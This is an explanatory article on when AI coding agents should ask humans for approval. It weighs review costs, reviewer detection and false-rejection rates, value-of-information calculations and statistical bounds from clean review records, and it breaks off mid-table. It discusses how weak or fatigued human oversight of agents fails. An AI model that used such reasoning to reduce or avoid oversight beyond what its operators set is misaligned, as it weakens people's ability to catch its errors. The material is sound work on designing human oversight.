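# How often AI systems should ask for human review, and when asking stops adding information

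## What asking a human involves, and what it costs

In human review of AI decisions, a person checks what an automated system has decided or proposes to do, then approves, rejects or corrects it. Radiologists do this when they read a scan that software has flagged, and programmers do it when a coding agent (a language model that runs commands and edits files on its own) stops to request permission for its next command. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems.

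A system that makes thousands of similar decisions can send all, some or none of them to a person, and each one it sends takes somebody's attention. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes continuous human oversight of all agent workflows as impractical at scale. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) says that programmers who use the company's coding agent face dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day. How often a system should ask depends on what the answers change, how reliable the person is and how disruptive the interruptions are.

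People often describe all such arrangements as keeping a "human in the loop". *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces the phrase to several traditions that have since merged. In aviation the human was there to prevent unintended harm, in autonomous weapons to authorise grave acts, and in machine learning to supply training data. These purposes imply different amounts of asking. If a law or a firm requires a person to be accountable for every large payment, each one needs approval, even if the person almost never refuses. For training data, asking about a sample of cases is usually enough.

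### How a decision reaches a person

The most familiar way to ask a human is the approval prompt, which stops an agent until a person allows or refuses its next action. According to Anthropic's documentation, a typical prompt in Claude Code shows a short description ("Run the test suite"), the exact command, and options to allow it, allow it and stop asking about commands of this form, or refuse it. Some prompts also offer a switch to automatic checking. The person can attach a comment, which the agent receives as the reason if the person refuses. A request can stay pending indefinitely, according to Anthropic's guide for developers.

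Few systems stop before every step. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a common alternative in which the agent runs by itself until it encounters a risk signal, such as sensitive data, an irreversible operation or confidence below a threshold, and then stops for human review. Escalation means sending a case to a human reviewer instead of letting the AI's decision stand. A designer can fix the triggers for escalation in advance, or leave some of them to software that monitors the run. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) gives unusual behaviour and accumulating cost as examples of patterns that might prompt a request for review partway through a run.

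In deferral, a form of escalation, the human makes the decision in place of the AI. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) studies a language model that answers queries and passes the doubtful ones to a queue of experts, whose answers replace its own. These experts have to produce an answer, whereas the reviewer of an approval prompt starts from a proposal and can accept it with a keystroke.

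An agent asks a clarifying question earlier, before it has settled on a proposal, because the instructions leave something open, such as which of two databases a new project should use. The user then supplies the missing fact or preference. Claude Code asks these questions as multiple choice, up to four at a time.

A person can also review an agent's actions afterward by inspecting the results or a sample of them, as a senior radiologist might audit last week's reports. This is the loosest of the four levels of human involvement in IMDA's framework. At the strictest level, a person approves every action. At the two levels in between, the agent needs approval for significant steps, such as writing to a database, or only for critical ones, such as deleting a database or paying more than a set amount.

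### What an answer can change

A reviewer's answer can correct the decision at hand and inform later ones. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction between real-time oversight, in which a person halts or overrides a single output, and systemic oversight, in which people watch many outputs and then retrain or redesign the system. An audit that comes too late to help a patient who has already had the wrong treatment can still reveal that the software misreads a certain kind of scan.

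Sometimes a person's answer also decides later cases automatically. When a Claude Code user picks "don't ask again" for a command such as the test suite, the program saves a rule, and matching commands in that project run without a prompt from then on, including any that the user would have refused on a closer look. Anthropic limits this risk by offering the option only where the prompt can display everything the rule would allow.

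More often the system learns statistically. In the set-up of Saketos and colleagues, each answer comes with a confidence level, and the system does not know at the start how accurate the model is at each level. It learns this only from completed expert reviews. If it accepts an answer without review, it never finds out whether the answer was right, so that case teaches it nothing about the model's accuracy. This is called selective feedback, because feedback arrives only for the cases that a human reviewed.

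Saketos and colleagues assume that the experts are always correct. If a real reviewer mistakenly approves a bad action, the action goes ahead and the system also records it as an example of a good one.

### What the asking costs

The same paper has a compact way of writing the costs down. With the symbols simplified, the system's cost in each round, as one query arrives, is

$$w\,n + r\,s + m\,(1-s)\,e.$$

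Here $n$ is the number of queries already waiting for an expert, $s$ is 1 if the system defers the new query and 0 if it lets the model's answer stand, and $e$ is 1 if that answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. The penalties are $w$ for every query in the queue, $r$ for each new deferral and $m$ for each wrong answer that goes out unreviewed. Because of the queue term, the penalty for asking an expert varies, so the same doubtful query may be worth deferring when the queue is short but not when forty others are waiting.

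The formula leaves out two drawbacks of asking for review. First, a reviewer may block a sound action (a false rejection), which wastes the work behind it and delays whatever depended on it. Second, each review takes attention, which leaves less for the reviewer's other reviews that day. Mitchell and colleagues point out that a person who approves an agent's steps has to judge each one as an expert would, keep track of a plan with many stages and remember what the agent has already done, usually while working on a task of their own. *Agent-Native Applications* warns that frequent or hurried requests can lower the quality of the reviews.

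### Measuring the reviewer

Two rates describe how well a person reviews. The detection rate is the probability that the reviewer rejects a harmful or wrong decision. The false rejection rate is the probability that the reviewer rejects a sound one.

An invented example shows how they work together. An agent makes 1,000 similar decisions a day, and 2% of them are harmful. A harmful action that goes through costs 500 (in any currency), a sound action wrongly blocked costs 20, and each review costs 1. The reviewer has a detection rate of 80% and a false rejection rate of 5%. None of these numbers comes from a real system. If the reviewer checks everything, an average day looks like this:

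| | Reviewer rejects | Reviewer approves |
|---|---|---|
| 20 harmful actions | 16 | 4 |
| 980 sound actions | 49 | 931 |

With no review, harmful actions cost 10,000 a day. Full review reduces the total cost to 3,980: 1,000 for the reviews, 2,000 for the four harmful actions the reviewer misses, and 980 for the sound actions blocked. The reviewer wrongly rejects only one sound action in twenty, but there are so many more sound actions than harmful ones that they make up three in four rejections.

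The detection rate and the false rejection rate tend to move together. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) applies signal detection theory to language models that oversee other models. The theory separates a reviewer's sensitivity, which is how different sound and flawed work look to them, from their criterion, which is how much evidence of a problem they want before rejecting. In the standard version, sensitivity is $d' = z(H) - z(F)$ and the criterion is $c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$, where $H$ is the detection rate, $F$ is the false rejection rate and $z$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The invented reviewer has $d' \approx 2.5$ and $c \approx 0.4$, so they lean towards approval. If the same person were more suspicious, with $c = 0$, they would catch about 89% of the harmful actions and block about 11% of the sound ones. A rise in the detection rate may therefore mean only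 that the reviewer has started rejecting more of everything.

Real detection rates are hard to observe, because nobody knows which approved actions were harmful until something breaks. The rejection rate is easy to count but is a poor measure of detection, since a reviewer who refused 6.5% of actions at random would match the invented reviewer's rejection rate and catch almost nothing. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) therefore asks for evidence beyond the number of approvals, including how long they take and the quality of a sample of them. It also recommends planting known errors among real cases and blocking them from taking effect. If approvals are a formality, the agent is in practice more autonomous than its owner's policy states. Anthropic measured a detection rate of 13.6% among paid testers who each faced one planted dangerous command, so the invented reviewer's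 80% may well be generous.

Reviewers may also disagree about which actions are harmful. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) had three language models, each simulating a reviewer with a different temperament, label 125 actions of a coding agent. The cautious one judged 45 of them safe and the pragmatic one 87. Overall agreement was 0.52, where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Models are a poor stand-in for people, and Turan deliberately chose hard cases. Still, a detection rate can be calculated only if someone can tell which actions were harmful, as the invented example assumes.

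### Review rate and the workload-error curve

The review rate is the share of decisions that a human reviews. Technical papers more often report coverage, the share left to the AI. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that a percentage without the expected number of human cases "does not define an operating policy". A review rate of 10% means 100 reviews a day for the invented agent and 10,000 for an agent that makes a hundred times as many decisions. Whether either is feasible depends on reviewer capacity, the number of reviews a person can do in a period before quality falls or a queue forms.

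The workload-error curve shows how many errors remain at each review rate, under a given rule for choosing cases. If the agent picks cases at random, the curve is a straight line from 20 harmful actions a day with no review to 4 with full review, and about 18 remain at a review rate of 10%. If the agent can instead rank its actions by risk, and 15 of the 20 harmful ones are among the 100 it ranks riskiest, reviewing those 100 stops 12 and leaves 8. Reviewing the other 900 stops only 4 more. No ranking can reduce the total below 4, because the reviewer misses 4 harmful actions even when every action is reviewed.

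*Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) traces the idea of deferring decisions to Chow's 1970 work on the trade-off between a classifier's errors and the cases it declines to decide. This trade-off is now usually plotted as a risk-coverage curve. Turan uses one to grade the automatic guard that sorts an agent's actions into those it allows and those it escalates. The curve plots the error rate among the allowed actions only, so it measures the guard's sorting but doesn't include errors the reviewer misses.

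### Two meanings of calibration

A system's confidence is calibrated when its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 2% of the actions it assigns a 2% risk prove harmful. Its rate of asking is calibrated when it asks only when the benefit of asking outweighs the burden. An agent can have either kind of calibration without the other. If the invented agent assigned a 2% risk to every action, its confidence would be perfectly calibrated, but it couldn't tell which actions to send for review. An agent whose probabilities are all too low can still ask about the right actions if it ranks them correctly by risk and someone has set the threshold for asking low enough to compensate.

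Whether to ask also depends on the stakes. A 2% chance of damage is tolerable when the agent edits a scratch file but alarming when it edits a production database. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, object to fixed confidence thresholds because such thresholds ignore this difference and need tuning for each task. They propose that the agent weigh the value of information, meaning the expected improvement in the outcome from learning the answer before acting, against the effort the question demands of the user. The costs and the two reviewer rates determine a break-even risk, the probability of error above which a review is worthwhile.

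Agents respond to being told that a user's time is more valuable. *LHAW* (2026), a study of tasks with missing information, varied the description of the user whom the agent could consult. The agent passed 64.9% of the tasks' checkpoints when it could consult a supervisor, and 56% when it could consult an executive, whose time the study treats as more valuable. But the average gain per question was higher with the executive, at 0.13% compared with 0.09%. This is a change in the sensible direction, though it doesn't show whether either rate of asking was the right one.

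### Why more review may bring less

Three separate things can make an extra review worth less than the one before it.

If the reviewer sees the riskiest decisions first, each further review covers a decision that was less likely to be wrong. This is true even if the reviewer never gets tired.

Once the system has seen enough human rulings on one kind of case, it can predict the next ruling, so asking again changes neither the current decision nor later decisions.

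Reviewers scrutinize requests less closely as similar ones accumulate. This decline, called approval fatigue, lowers the value of every review, including reviews of the cases that most need scrutiny.

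## Estimating the value of a single question

Before a system asks a person anything, it can work out what it would do if nobody answered: take the action with the best expected result, given what it knows. It can also work out what it would do after each answer it might receive. The value of information is the expected result of the best action after the answer, minus the expected result of the best action without it. Dong and colleagues, whose agent calculates this quantity before each question, trace the idea to a 1961 book by Raiffa and Schlaifer and a 1966 paper by Howard. In symbols it is

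$$\sum_y P(y)\,V(b_y) - V(b).$$

Here $b$ is the system's current beliefs, and $V(b)$ is the expected result of the best action under them. Each possible answer $y$ has probability $P(y)$ and would change the beliefs to $b_y$. Any loss caused by asking is subtracted afterwards.

The invented coding agent from the previous section loses 500 when a harmful action goes through and 20 when someone blocks a sound one. If an action carries a 2% risk of harm, the expected loss is 10 from allowing it and 19.6 from blocking it, so without help the agent allows it. A reviewer who was never wrong would remove the whole loss, so the value of perfect information is 10, and no review of that action can be worth more. This ceiling is highest, at about 19, when the risk is 3.8%, because allowing and blocking then have the same expected loss.

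Real reviewers give imperfect information. The reviewer in this example catches 80% of harmful actions and rejects 5% of sound ones, so the expected loss after a review is 2 from missed harm plus 0.98 from blocked sound actions. Without review the expected loss is 10, so the reviewer's answer is worth 7.02. Subtracting 1 for the review leaves 6.02 per action, or 6,020 a day over 1,000 actions, which matches the saving from full review.

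However uncertain the system is, a question has no value if every answer would lead to the same decision. Suppose the agent thinks an action has a 50% chance of being harmful. Without asking, it would block the action, with an expected loss of 10. If it asked and the reviewer approved, the risk would fall only to about 17%, because this reviewer misses one harmful action in five. Allowing the action would then have an expected loss of about 87, compared with about 17 for blocking it. The agent should block the action whatever the reviewer answers, so it has no reason to ask. Yet an agent that escalated its least certain cases first would start with this one.

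Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, give the general argument that a question has value only if the answer could change the system's action. If a system updates its beliefs correctly, its later beliefs, averaged over the possible answers, equal its present ones. The expected result of any fixed action is therefore the same before and after asking. The same argument shows that the value is never negative, since a system can always ignore an unhelpful answer.

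An approval prompt usually lacks that safeguard, because the reviewer's decision is final. If the agent had to obey the reviewer about the 50% action, the average loss from asking would be 51.5, compared with 10 from blocking the action without asking.

### Allow, block or ask

Let $p$ be the risk that an action is harmful, $D$ the damage if it goes through, $B$ the cost of blocking a sound action and $k$ the cost of a review. As before, $H$ is the detection rate and $F$ the false rejection rate. If the reviewer's ruling is final, the expected costs are

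$$\text{allow: } Dp \qquad \text{block: } B(1-p) \qquad \text{ask: } k + Dp(1-H) + B(1-p)F.$$

Asking becomes cheaper than allowing at the break-even risk,

$$p_{\text{low}} = \frac{k + BF}{DH + BF}.$$

There is also an upper limit, above which the agent does better to block the action without troubling anyone:

$$p_{\text{high}} = \frac{B(1-F) - k}{B(1-F) + D(1-H)}.$$

For the invented reviewer these come to 2/401 and 18/119, so asking is worthwhile when the risk is between about 0.5% and 15%. If the detection rate drops from 80% to 13.6%, the rate Anthropic measured among paid testers, and everything else stays the same, asking is worthwhile only between about 2.9% and 4.0%. The table gives the expected cost per action at several levels of risk.

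| Risk | Allow | Block | Ask (80% detection) | Ask (13.6% detection) | Ask (13.6%, no false rejections) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5 | 20.0 | 2.1 | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| 1% | 5.0 | 19.8 | 3.0 | 6.3 | 5.3 |
| 2% | 10.0 | 19.6 | 4.0 | 10.6 | 9.6 |
| 3.5% | 17.5 | 19.3 | 5.5 | 17.1 | 16.1 |
| 10% | 50.0 | 18.0 | 11.9 | 45.1 | 44.2 |
| 20% | 100.0 | 16.0 | 21.8 | 88.2 | 87.4 |

The inattentive reviewer is worth consulting only where allowing and blocking have nearly equal expected losses, since weak evidence can change the decision there. At a risk of 2%, consulting this reviewer is a net loss, because each review prevents 1.36 of expected damage but takes 1 in attention and loses another 0.98 by blocking sound actions.

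The last column assumes no false rejections. A reviewer who misses six dangerous commands in seven is probably approving nearly everything, so a 5% false rejection rate may be too high for them. Under this assumption, asking is worthwhile between about 1.5% and 4.2%. That range includes the 2% action, where asking now saves 0.36. Whether to review the agent's typical action therefore depends on how often an inattentive reviewer blocks sound work, which is easy to overlook when worrying about missed harm.

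A low detection rate can also mean that asking is not worthwhile at any level of risk. With a 5% false rejection rate, this happens when the reviewer catches fewer than about one in ten harmful actions.

### Interrupting a user

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) analysed the same three-way choice for software that guesses what its user wants. Its example was LookOut, an add-on to Microsoft's Outlook email program. When the user opened a message, LookOut used a text classifier to estimate the probability that they would want to schedule something. The classifier was trained on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to the calendar. LookOut could then do nothing, ask whether the user wanted help, or open the calendar and fill in an appointment.

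Horvitz assigns each option two utilities, one for when the user wants the service and one for when they don't. Opening the calendar is the best outcome if the user wants it and the worst if they don't. Asking is a little worse than providing a wanted service without asking, and much better than providing an unwanted one. The expected utility of each option is a straight line when plotted against the probability that the user wants help. The lines cross at two thresholds. The software should do nothing below the lower threshold, ask between the two, and act above the upper one.

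The three costs in the coding example are also straight lines. The important difference is that a reviewer may not know whether a command is dangerous, whereas LookOut's user knows whether they want a meeting in their calendar.

The thresholds shift with the user's circumstances. If the user is absorbed in another task, an unwanted calendar window does more harm, so LookOut should require a higher probability that the user wants the window before opening it. The threshold is lower on a large screen because the window covers less of it. It is also lower when the user is in a hurry, because failing to help then does more harm.

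Horvitz also treats timing as part of the burden a question puts on the user. He measured how long several users spent on a message before turning to the calendar, and found that the delay grew with message length along an S-shaped curve. LookOut used this curve to hold back its offer until the user had probably finished reading. If the user ignored the offer, it disappeared after a wait that depended on how likely they were to want help. An agent with other work to do could likewise hold a request until its user reached a pause.

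Users could set the utilities themselves or choose the two thresholds. Horvitz points out that choosing a threshold directly still implies a set of utilities. If the owner of the invented agent tells it to ask only when the risk exceeds 2%, and the reviewer catches 80% of harmful actions, the owner is in effect setting the loss from a harmful action at about 124 instead of 500. The paper explains LookOut's design and reports the timing measurements, but does not include a trial comparing these rules with simpler ones.

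### Clarifying questions chosen by value

LookOut had only a narrow set of questions to ask. An agent with an ambiguous request has to think of a question as well as decide whether to ask it, and it needs probabilities for intentions that nobody has listed in advance. Two papers from 2026 have a language model estimate these quantities while it works, with no extra training. The procedure in Dong and colleagues goes as follows:

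1. The model assigns a probability to each thing the user might want.
2. It calculates the expected utility of the best action under those probabilities.
3. It drafts a few yes/no or multiple-choice questions. For each one, it predicts how the user would answer under each possible intention, which gives the probability of each answer.
4. It imagines receiving each answer, re-estimates the probabilities and finds the best action again. The average utility over the answers, minus the figure from step 2, is the value of the question.
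5. It subtracts a fixed cost per question. If the best question still has a positive value, the agent asks it and starts again with the reply. Otherwise it acts.

Dong and colleagues tested this with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on guessing games, flight recommendations and online shopping. In one game, the agent had to identify one of 100 animals for a reward of 1. In the other, it had to diagnose one of 15 diseases for a reward of 10. In the flight task, the agent saw five of a user's past choices and had to predict which of three new flights the user would prefer. In the shopping task, the researchers had removed details such as size and colour from the requests. The baselines were agents that never asked, asked a fixed number of questions, asked when the model was unsure, or asked until the model's stated confidence reached a threshold.

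The method matched or beat the best-tuned baseline in 18 of 20 conditions. On the flight task with GPT-4.1, it averaged 1.5 questions to earn the same reward that a fixed rule earned with four. On the shopping task, when each question carried a small penalty, it did no better than a 90% confidence threshold. An example from the guessing games shows the effect of stakes. The agent settled on "alpaca" after eight questions at 55% confidence because the penalty for a wrong guess was small. A 90% threshold would have continued to the seventeenth question before making the same guess. In the medical game, the threshold stopped at the wrong disease after nine questions, while the agent using the value calculation asked thirteen and identified the right one.

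The researchers also varied the cost of a question in the combined games, using Gemini:

| Cost per question | Best baseline | Baseline's score | Value-of-information score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 90% confidence threshold | 8.30 | 8.64 |
| 0.02 | 90% confidence threshold | 6.88 | 7.72 |
| 0.05 | Five questions every time | 3.65 | 5.01 |
| 0.10 | 50% confidence threshold | 2.28 | 1.38 |
| 0.20 | Never ask | 0 | −0.96 |

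The method lost at the two highest penalties per question, and at the highest it did worse than an agent that never asked. With accurate estimates, that should have happened only by chance, because the method asks only when the expected gain from a question exceeds the penalty. It most likely overestimated the value of the answers. The same models' probabilities were reasonably well calibrated for animals but less so for diseases, where the rewards were larger.

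The agent in Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' paper works in a similar way but writes its guesses about the user's intention as sentences. In the main test it keeps five guesses, weights them by how well they fit the conversation, and drafts five questions. For each question, it simulates one user reply per guess, drafts the answer it would then give, and scores that answer against the guess. Each question carries a penalty that depends on how many words the user has to read and write beyond a set number.

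Users sometimes point out a wrong answer, so this agent can also learn by acting without asking first. It adds the expected benefit of a correction to the value of acting, and asks first only if asking is still worth more.

The test used a dataset of 2,000 ambiguous questions. One language model played the user, and another graded the answers from 0 to 1. One of the questions was who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, a film with several remakes. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. The agent's answer is final in the first pair of columns, and the user can correct it in the second.

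| Rule for asking | Questions | Correctness | Questions and corrections | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 0 | 0.495 | 0 | 0.495 |
| Reason in words, then decide | 3.8 | 0.541 | 5.1 | 0.568 |
| Ask until uncertainty is low | 3.9 | 0.522 | 11.9 | 0.541 |
| Information gain, small word budget | 2.0 | 0.526 | 3.6 | 0.560 |
| Information gain, large word budget | 9.1 | 0.536 | 10.2 | 0.556 |
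| Value of information, small word budget | 1.9 | 0.537 | 2.2 | 0.564 |
| Value of information, large word budget | 5.6 | 0.553 | 3.9 | 0.562 |

The differences in correctness are small, and a model shown the right answer in advance scored only 0.619. The highest score with final answers, 0.564, came from a baseline that drafted twenty responses at each turn, took a vote on whether to ask and used more than three times as much text. The saving in questions is clearer, since with a small word budget the value-of-information agent asked half as many questions as the agent that reasoned in words and scored almost the same on correctness.

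When users could correct mistakes, the large-budget agent cut its questions from 5.6 to 2.6, and the user had to step in less often overall, even counting the corrections. With every baseline in the table that asked questions, the user had to step in more often. Asking for approval is also less worthwhile when mistakes can be fixed. If the invented agent's harmful actions could be undone for 50 each, the break-even risk would rise from 0.5% to about 5%.

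Information gain, the rule in the middle rows, measures how much a question is expected to reduce uncertainty. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) argues for this rule because models without an explicit signal for reducing uncertainty tend to ask safe, generic questions that reveal little. But information gain doesn't account for what the agent will do with the answer. In the test, the agent using this rule kept asking questions after the extra certainty had stopped improving its replies.

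The second test was a simulated kitchen, where an agent had to cook while respecting preferences the user hadn't mentioned, such as non-dairy milk. With examples of other users to draw on, the agent satisfied 56% to 59% of preferences. A model trained to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked roughly five times as many questions. An agent that always asked did about six percentage points worse than the one that asked selectively.

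None of these results involved real users. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues had nine people check a sample of the simulated user's verdicts, the people accepted 10 of the 18 answers the simulated user had rejected. The tests may therefore overstate how often a real user would need to correct the agent.

The researchers also tried a simulated user who answered one question in five with non-answers such as "I don't remember exactly". The value-of-information agent still gave the most correct final answers. But the agent can recognize that a reply like this contains no information, whereas a reviewer who approves a harmful command without reading it gives no sign of having skipped it.

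A model can sometimes avoid asking a clarifying question by covering several interpretations in its answer. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite answered the Santa question by listing actors from several versions. With some reasoning enabled, direct answers of this kind outscored every method that asked questions, though the grading did not penalise length. This approach works for a film quiz, but not when an agent has to choose between incompatible actions, such as deleting a database or keeping it.

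### When the reviewer sees what the AI sees

A clarifying question asks for something the user knows and the agent doesn't. A reviewer of a proposed command may see only the command, the files and the agent's description, all of which the agent has already taken into account.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models this overlap mathematically. In the model, a person receives advice from an AI and then decides. The marginal value of the advice is the value of both sources used together minus the value of the person's own information. The definition also works in reverse, so a reviewer's marginal value to an AI is the value of both sources together minus the value of the AI's own information.

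In the model, the world contains many small, independent clues about the truth, and the human reviewer and the AI each average the clues they see. If the AI has already seen every clue the reviewer sees, its average includes them all, so the review adds nothing, even if the reviewer would do very well alone. Real AI systems misread evidence, so a second look at the same material can still catch mistakes. But it cannot supply a fact missing from the material, such as whether anyone still uses the database.

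Amin and colleagues use the example of a disease that affects one person in a thousand to show how much independent evidence can add. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and raise a false alarm for 1% of healthy patients. If one of them flags a patient, the chance of disease is only 6.5%. If both do, and they relied on separate evidence, it is 83%. But if they read the same scan in the same way, the second flag adds no information and the chance is still 6.5%. A doctor who took the AI's agreement as independent confirmation would wrongly put it at 83%.

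The paper calls this mistake correlation neglect. Measure the strength of each source by its precision, the inverse of its variance, and let $t$, $h$ and $a$ be the precisions of the background knowledge, the person's evidence and the AI's advice. Let $\lambda$ be the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. A person who treats the two sources as independent then has an expected squared error of

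$$\frac{1}{T} + \frac{2\lambda a}{T^2}, \qquad T = t + h + a.$$

The first term is the error the person would have if the sources were independent, and the second is the error added by their overlap. Without the AI, the person's error would be $1/(t+h)$, so advice always helps if less than half of the AI's clues are redundant. If more than half are redundant, advice helps only when $a$ exceeds $(t+h)(2\lambda - 1)$, and a weaker AI makes the person's decisions worse.

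Suppose $t$ and $h$ are both 1 and two thirds of the AI's clues are redundant. The person with advice then does better than both the person alone and the AI alone only if the AI's precision is between roughly 0.7 and 1.1 times the person's. Once more than three quarters of the clues are redundant, the person with advice never does better than the better of the two alone. Advice would never make a person do worse if they allowed correctly for the overlap.

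Someone who reads an agent's explanation before ruling on its proposal is in much the same position as the person in this model. They may count their agreement with the explanation as a second piece of evidence, though it partly repeats the first. Amin and colleagues suggest training AI systems to predict what people miss and designing interfaces that reduce the double-counting. For approvals, it would also help to send the question to someone who knows something the agent does not.

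Overlap also makes the break-even calculation less reliable, because the calculation uses the same detection rate at every level of risk. A harmful command that looks safe to the agent will often look safe to a person reading the same text. If so, the hypothetical reviewer catches fewer than 80% of the harmful actions that the agent rates at 1% risk, and asking becomes worthwhile only at some risk above 0.5%.

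### Estimating the inputs

An estimate of an action's risk can come from a classifier trained on past cases, as in LookOut, or from a language model's own probabilities. Either way, someone has to check the estimates against outcomes, because poorly calibrated probabilities can make questions look more valuable than they are, as the medical game shows.

The loss from blocking a sound action is mostly the time it takes to notice the mistake and redo the work, which an organisation can record. The false rejection rate is also fairly easy to measure. In the invented example, the reviewer rejects 65 actions a day, 49 of them sound, so carefully rechecking one day's rejections would show that most were mistaken.

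An owner can time a review, but the burden of the interruption also depends on what else the person was doing and, if several agents share one reviewer, on who else is waiting. Dong and colleagues assign the same burden to every question and call an accurate model of mental effort a major open challenge. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues let the user set a word budget. In both cases the burden is an assumption, but a moderate error does limited damage. If the burden of a review on the invented agent's owner were 2 instead of 1, the break-even risk would rise from 0.5% to about 0.75%.

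The cost of a harmful action has a much larger effect. If the true figure were 5,000 instead of 500, the break-even risk would fall to 0.05%. Serious incidents are rare and vary widely, so past records may be a poor guide. An owner can still roughly estimate the range by working out what it would take to restore a deleted database or recover a mistaken payment.

The detection rate is the hardest input to obtain. The invented reviewer approves 935 actions a day, of which 4 are harmful, so an auditor would have to recheck about 230 approvals to find one miss, and would have to be better at spotting harm than the original reviewer. Planting known errors is quicker. About 60 of them would usually be enough to estimate an 80% detection rate to within ten percentage points, if the reviewer treats them like any other case. But they measure detection only for the kinds of harm that somebody thought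 to plant. The calculation requires the detection rate for harmful actions that the agent rates as fairly safe, which depends on how much of the agent's evidence the reviewer shares. Amin and colleagues leave measuring that overlap to future work.

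## What repeated reviews of similar decisions still teach

The break-even calculation takes the risk of an action as given. An agent that makes many similar decisions, such as deleting files after each build, can estimate that risk from past reviews. The simplest approach assumes that all these decisions have the same unknown chance of being wrong. Each review that finds no error then lowers the estimate, but by less than the one before.

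### Estimating an unknown error rate

The beta-binomial model turns this into arithmetic. It represents the system's beliefs about the error rate as a beta distribution, Beta($a$, $b$), with mean $a/(a+b)$. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, explain that holding these beliefs is like having already seen $a$ errors in $a+b$ cases. If reviewers then find $r$ errors in $n$ new cases, the estimated error rate becomes

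$$\frac{a+r}{a+b+n}.$$

Suppose the hypothetical coding agent starts as if it had already seen 1 error in 50 cases, and its reviewer never makes a mistake. After $n$ reviews that find no errors, the estimated error rate is $1/(50+n)$.

| Clean reviews so far | Estimated error rate | Drop from one more clean review (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 0.039 |
| 50 | 1% | 0.0099 |
| 150 | 0.5% | 0.0025 |
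| 350 | 0.25% | 0.0006 |

After 150 clean reviews, the estimate reaches 0.5%, the break-even risk in the running example. The next clean review would lower it only about a sixteenth as much as the first one did. If that review instead found a harmful action, the estimate would jump to 1%, and it would take about 200 more clean reviews to bring it back to 0.5%.

The figure of 150 reviews depends on how firmly the agent held its first estimate. If the 2% estimate had the weight of only 5 cases, 15 clean reviews would lower it to 0.5%. If it had the weight of 500 cases, that would take 1,500. An owner who picks a starting estimate without considering how much weight it carries has therefore left the amount of review almost entirely open.

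Winkler and colleagues use a medical example to show how much starting beliefs matter. An old contrast agent for X-rays caused a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 patients, and none of the first 167 patients given a new one had the reaction. Statisticians often use starting beliefs that are meant to be neutral, but depending on which they choose, the 95% upper limit on the new agent's risk can be anywhere from almost zero to 1.8%. The paper recommends using what people already know. Someone who expected the new agent to resemble the old one, and was 95% sure that its risk was below 0.75%, would hold beliefs with as much weight as data from about 28 patients. After the 167 cases without a reaction, they would estimate the risk at 0.022%. For a coding agent, the record of an earlier version could serve as the starting point, with less weight to account for whatever has changed.

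### What a clean record rules out

An owner may want to know how high the error rate could still be, as well as its probable value. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of $n$ clean reviews in a row is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% gives a 95% upper bound on the error rate of $1-0.05^{1/n}$, which is close to $3/n$. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons reporting keyhole operations with no complications, for series of more than 30 patients.

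Some systems stop asking after ten clean approvals. In *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, Taneja and Weber (2026) point out that ten clean trials cannot exclude a failure rate as high as 25.9%. They calculate that an owner who tolerates a 2% failure rate needs 149 clean approvals, and one who tolerates 0.5% needs 598. Both work for Pheo, a company that develops a permission gate for agents. The 25.9% is an upper bound, not the chance that the next action fails. That chance would be about 8% if every failure rate had seemed equally likely at the start.

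So 150 clean reviews support an upper bound of 2% and, with the beliefs above, an estimate of 0.5%. The agent should compare the estimate with the break-even risk, because the expected loss from allowing an action is the damage multiplied by the average error rate. An agent that used the upper bound would need about 600 clean reviews to get down to 0.5%. It would need the extra 450 because of the 95% confidence convention, not because of the damage mistakes cause.

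Using a bound can also backfire. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive for a rare metabolic disorder in a screening programme that had given about 13,000 correct negatives. The chance that she had the disorder is 1.8% using the rule-of-three bound on the false positive rate, but 5.3% using the average rate that Winkler and colleagues estimated from all the evidence. The bound looks cautious about the test, but it makes the disorder seem about a third as likely. A bound is more suitable when an owner has promised to keep errors below some limit and must show they have done so.

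### Correcting for the reviewer

A clean record may also mean that the reviewer overlooked the errors. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to summarising medical studies, advises readers of a "zero events" result to ask how thorough the search was as well as how many patients it covered. If a reviewer detects a share $H$ of harmful actions, the chance of finding one in any given case is $pH$ instead of $p$. The upper bound becomes roughly

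$$\frac{3}{n \times H}.$$

Epidemiologists make the same correction for imperfect tests. The protocol for *REal-time Assessment of Community Transmission (REACT) of SARS-CoV-2 virus*, a survey of coronavirus infection in England, assumed that a home swab detects 65% of infections. It planned 476 tests in each local authority, so that finding no positives there would rule out a prevalence above 1.2%. The formula above gives 1.0%, or 1.2% if the 3 is replaced by 3.7, the value for the upper end of a two-sided interval.

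The table applies the correction to 150 approvals in which nobody noticed anything wrong. The lowest detection rate is the one Anthropic measured among its testers.

| Detection rate | Equivalent perfect reviews | 95% upper bound | Estimated error rate, starting from 1 in 50 | Approvals needed to reach 0.5% |
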